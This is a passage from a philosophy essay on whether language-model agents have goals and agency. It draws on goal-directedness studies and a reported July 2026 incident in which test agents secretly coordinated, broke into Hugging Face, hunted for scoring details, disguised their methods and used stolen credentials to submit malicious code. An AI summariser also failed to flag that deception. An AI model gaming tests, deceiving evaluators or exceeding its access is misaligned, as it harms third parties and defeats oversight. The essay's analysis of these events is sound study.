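Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban network's route by altering its internal map. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with the language model, replacing some of its activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the player was elsewhere. Replacing a single layer's activity at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect on the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the squares of the written maze or just before the model named its move. Replacing every layer at the written maze is close to giving the model a different maze to read, so the experiment shows that the maze affects the moves, but not that the decoded map does.

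We can also test the causal condition from outside, by checking how far a stated goal governs what an agent does. The difficulty is that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved had it used its abilities fully:

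goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17 cm. Suppose, to use invented results, that a model's towers should average 16.8 cm, based on how well it measures blocks when that is the whole task, but they average 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair divided by its expected gain, (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A model that measured less accurately, and so was expected to average only 16.2 cm, would score 1 if it reached that height.

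Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when the task involved gathering information. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. More readings would have made its estimates more accurate, since a single reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by 0.9 cm, while the average of nine readings is off by 0.3 cm.

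Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when prompted to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do.

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the score measures only commitment to the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. Similarly, a person who stops checking their work because it is late still has the goal of getting it right.

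The models tested are also old for this field. In July 2026, agents running on a newer OpenAI model, which the company called "highly persistent", worked for days on tasks that had no solution. The complaint that language models give up too easily no longer applies to all of them.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets a causal requirement that language-model agents can meet more easily than Shepherd's. It holds that an agent controls an action if one of the agent's mental states makes the difference to whether the action happens. The agent would not have acted without that state, and with it would also have acted in other similar circumstances. For example, a tower appears in runs where the agent has the instruction to build one, but not in runs where we delete that instruction.

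But the climber whose hand always opens in fright when he intends to let go also passes this test, even though he could not let go on the count of three. An agent told to wait for a certain file to appear before it starts will usually wait, and one told to build the shorter of two towers first will usually do so. This is better evidence for the causal condition, because the actions depend on the details of the instruction and not merely on its presence.

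### Weights, instances and characters

Suppose an AI agent spends a day trying to repair a program. Shepherd's ownership condition requires the goal of repairing it to belong to the agent, but "the agent" could refer to several things. List says that states such as goals belong to the whole system that the computer implements, not to the computer, just as a person makes a choice and her brain does not. That rules out the chips but leaves at least four candidates.

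| Possible owner | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| The weights | The same goal turns up in run after run, whatever the prompt |
| One running instance | The goal lasts through the run, combines with what that run has learned, and can conflict with the goals of other instances |
| The character portrayed | The goal changes when the model plays someone else, although the weights and tools stay the same |
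| The model with its tools and notes | Taking away the notes or tools removes the goal and doesn't merely frustrate it |

The same weights can run thousands of instances at once, each with a different task, so the goal of repairing this program can hardly belong to the weights. The pull towards useless keys more plausibly does. So does the readiness to make an effort, since Everitt and colleagues found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of their main tasks, though this readiness is more like a character trait than a goal.

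Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a part. The same model can write as a loyal butler or a pirate. A chatbot's professed wishes may be no more real than Sherlock Holmes's desire to catch Moriarty. The comparison is weaker for an agent whose tools let it act in the world. If an actor playing a burglar opens a real safe and takes the money, we can't explain his behaviour by saying that only the character wanted the money.

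The July agents provide unusual evidence about ownership. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a test of hacking skills that OpenAI gave to a large number of agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found and used a way to leave one another messages. About 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

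About 95% of these agents ran on one research model and so had the same weights, but they took different names and kept track of who was who. One agent that was running short of budget gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer took over the research and later directed many other agents. If goals belong to instances, the two agents had matching goals, one after the other, but if goals belong to a model together with its notes, a single goal may have outlived the first instance.

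Some agents also asked others to run experiments that would probably ruin the helpers' own chances of passing. One agent that was asked tried to put it off for two hours, while another pressed it to keep its word. It weighed its remaining budget against the value of the results to the other agents, and seems to have agreed. Each instance apparently had the goal of passing its own test, since the agents would have had nothing to bargain over if the only goals had belonged to the shared weights or to the group. The willingness to help is more plausibly a disposition of the weights, because it appeared in many agents with different tasks, though they had also all been reading the same messages.

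The criterion of integration supports treating the single instance as the owner of the task it was given. The reluctant agent's goal of passing combined with its beliefs about its budget, its chances and the needs of others to determine what it did. In the case of the woman's anarchic hand and the fish bones, the hand's goal did not combine with beliefs in this way.

### A motive for the July agents

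Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared. They concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers.

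METR had another AI model tag the reasons given by each of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
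| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these tags carefully, and says that the first two motives were often hard to tell apart.

This applies Dennett's intentional stance to real machines, and it explains much of the agents' behaviour by a false belief. The agents had already found an unauthorised way to produce the answers they needed, but they thought the scorer would read the record of each run and reject any answer they had not obtained by the intended method. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have handed in the answers and received full marks.

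Someone who knew how the test really worked and assumed that the agents wanted to pass it would have predicted that they would submit their answers and stop. Once we account for their false belief, we expect them to carry on, look for details of the scoring and try to disguise how they got their answers, and they did all three. We also expect an agent that thinks it has already spoiled its record to be more willing to take risks for others, because it has less to lose. One such agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

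The motive does not explain why many agents joined with no clear idea of how the attack would help them, or why some helped others even though it left them significantly worse off. We can add a desire to help to the explanation, but only if it predicts something new. It does predict that agents would share their discoveries freely and would not free-ride on others' work, and METR found that they generally behaved this way.

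Nobody could have predicted from the agents' beliefs and desires that a large share of them would stop at the same moment on 12 July. METR thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down. Similarly, Dennett's chess player can't predict from the computer's beliefs and desires that somebody will unplug it.

### What an account of their training would add

A design-level explanation would start with how the agents and the test were built. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by the intended method, so agents looked for other ways to pass. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain why they readily took orders from one another.

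METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. The answer would help developers decide what to change and could let them predict which other models would behave the same way. Knowing that these agents had the goal of learning about the scoring is not enough to do either.

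Training may also explain behavior that looks odd from the intentional stance. The agents tried to disguise their actions but not their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record would have seen both. OpenAI tries to avoid using this reasoning in training, and METR suggests that the agents may therefore have learned to write it without regard to who reads it.

If we knew only that training had strengthened whatever produced a passing score, we couldn't explain why the agents spent days investigating the scorer instead of submitting their answers at once. To explain that, we also need to know how they believed they were being scored, a belief they had formed by reading a research paper about the test. Someone could run the test again with a version of the paper that ruled out the kind of scoring they believed in. If the new agents simply submitted their answers, the result would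 be strong evidence that the content of the belief had guided the first agents' behavior.

A complete account of the network's calculations would include this belief in some form, just as Nozick's Martians would have all the facts about a stockbroker. But it would not be obvious from that account that hundreds of agents, running different commands for different tasks, were doing the same thing for the same reason.

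### Evidence of agency, or all there is to it?

Philosophers who accept METR's explanation can still disagree about what it establishes. List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think gravity consists in being a good explanation.

Interpretationists, including Dennett by 1981, make the stronger claim that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than behaving in ways that they explain well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that, on this view, even very simple creatures could have them. *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, 2025) applies the view to chatbots. For an interpretationist, if wanting to know how the test was scored explains the July agents' behaviour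 well enough, then they did want to know, and no discovery about their internal activity could show that they only seemed to. For List, such a discovery could count against saying that they wanted to know, so experiments like the one with the mazes matter more.

One objection to ascribing beliefs to chatbots is that they give inconsistent answers when people rephrase a question. List replies, following Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that a system trained only to predict text might still form beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Whether it does is largely an empirical question, which is easier to investigate in agents that run for days, because a stable belief should keep affecting what they do. The July agents' belief about the scoring affected their behavior for several days. But they kept repeating it to one another, so it may have persisted as much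 because of the shared messages as because of anything stable inside each agent.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung replaces a yes-or-no answer with a profile of five dimensions: how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and how far it acts for reasons. An ordinary chatbot can plan in words but has little direct effect on anything except its reader. Putting the same model in a loop with tools raises it on several dimensions. METR's findings would place the July agents well above a chatbot in autonomy and planning, while leaving open how far they acted for reasons. A profile is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, but it doesn't specify how high a system must score to own its goals.

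### Objections from life

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, deny that language models are autonomous agents and describe ChatGPT as a library that talks. They apply the three requirements for minimal agency that Barandiaran helped devise and that *E. coli* meets. A language model fails the individuality requirement because its own activity does not produce it, and the normativity requirement because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the asymmetry requirement because it is not the lasting source of its interaction with its surroundings.

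The third objection is much weaker for agents that run for days. A chatbot waits for its user to write something, whereas the July agents started projects, recruited helpers and looked for new opportunities without hearing again from the people who launched them.

The objection about norms is harder to judge. The agents' instructions allowed only the intended method, so no one had given them the goal of deceiving the scorer. But they adopted deception as a means of passing, which was a goal they had been given. Barandiaran and Almendros could fairly say that finding its own way to reach an assigned goal does not give an agent goals of its own.

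Running for longer does not answer the objection about individuality. The agents backed up their notes, but OpenAI supplied the computers, the electricity and the weights, and nothing the agents did kept these in existence. Some agreed to experiments that could end their own runs. This seems unlike the behavior of a self-maintaining system, although male *Antechinus* die as a result of mating. If self-maintenance is necessary for agency, then these systems are not agents, however well they plan. The July events give little reason to think that it is necessary.

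Michael Tomasello also starts from living things, but puts less weight on survival. *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) describes an agent as a feedback system that directs its own behaviour towards goals and monitors the results, a category that excludes the simplest animals. The title of his 2025 article, *How to Make Artificial Agents More Like Natural Agents*, implies that the artificial ones fall short. Language-model agents do compare results with goals and change course. The clearest difference is that an animal has standing goals, such as eating and avoiding predators, while an AI agent usually does nothing until someone gives it a task.

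### Counterfeit people

In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, Dennett called for laws against making or passing on machines that pose as human beings, with penalties like those for counterfeiting money. He warned that we easily slip into the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly, and that even experts find this almost impossible to resist.

This is consistent with his earlier view that our inclination to ascribe beliefs to a system counts for little unless doing so helps us predict its behavior. He also did not think that every system with beliefs is a person. Nobody mistakes a chess computer for a person, so it is not a counterfeit person.

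The warning applies less to METR's explanation than to a user's sense that a chatbot cares about them. The July agents were not trying to charm anyone, and much of the evidence for their motive is what they did over several days. But METR also relied on what they wrote, which often sounded very human. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the messages. A model could learn such a phrase from the human writing in its training data, whether or not anything in the agent resembles excitement.

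METR could not read all the records itself, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.
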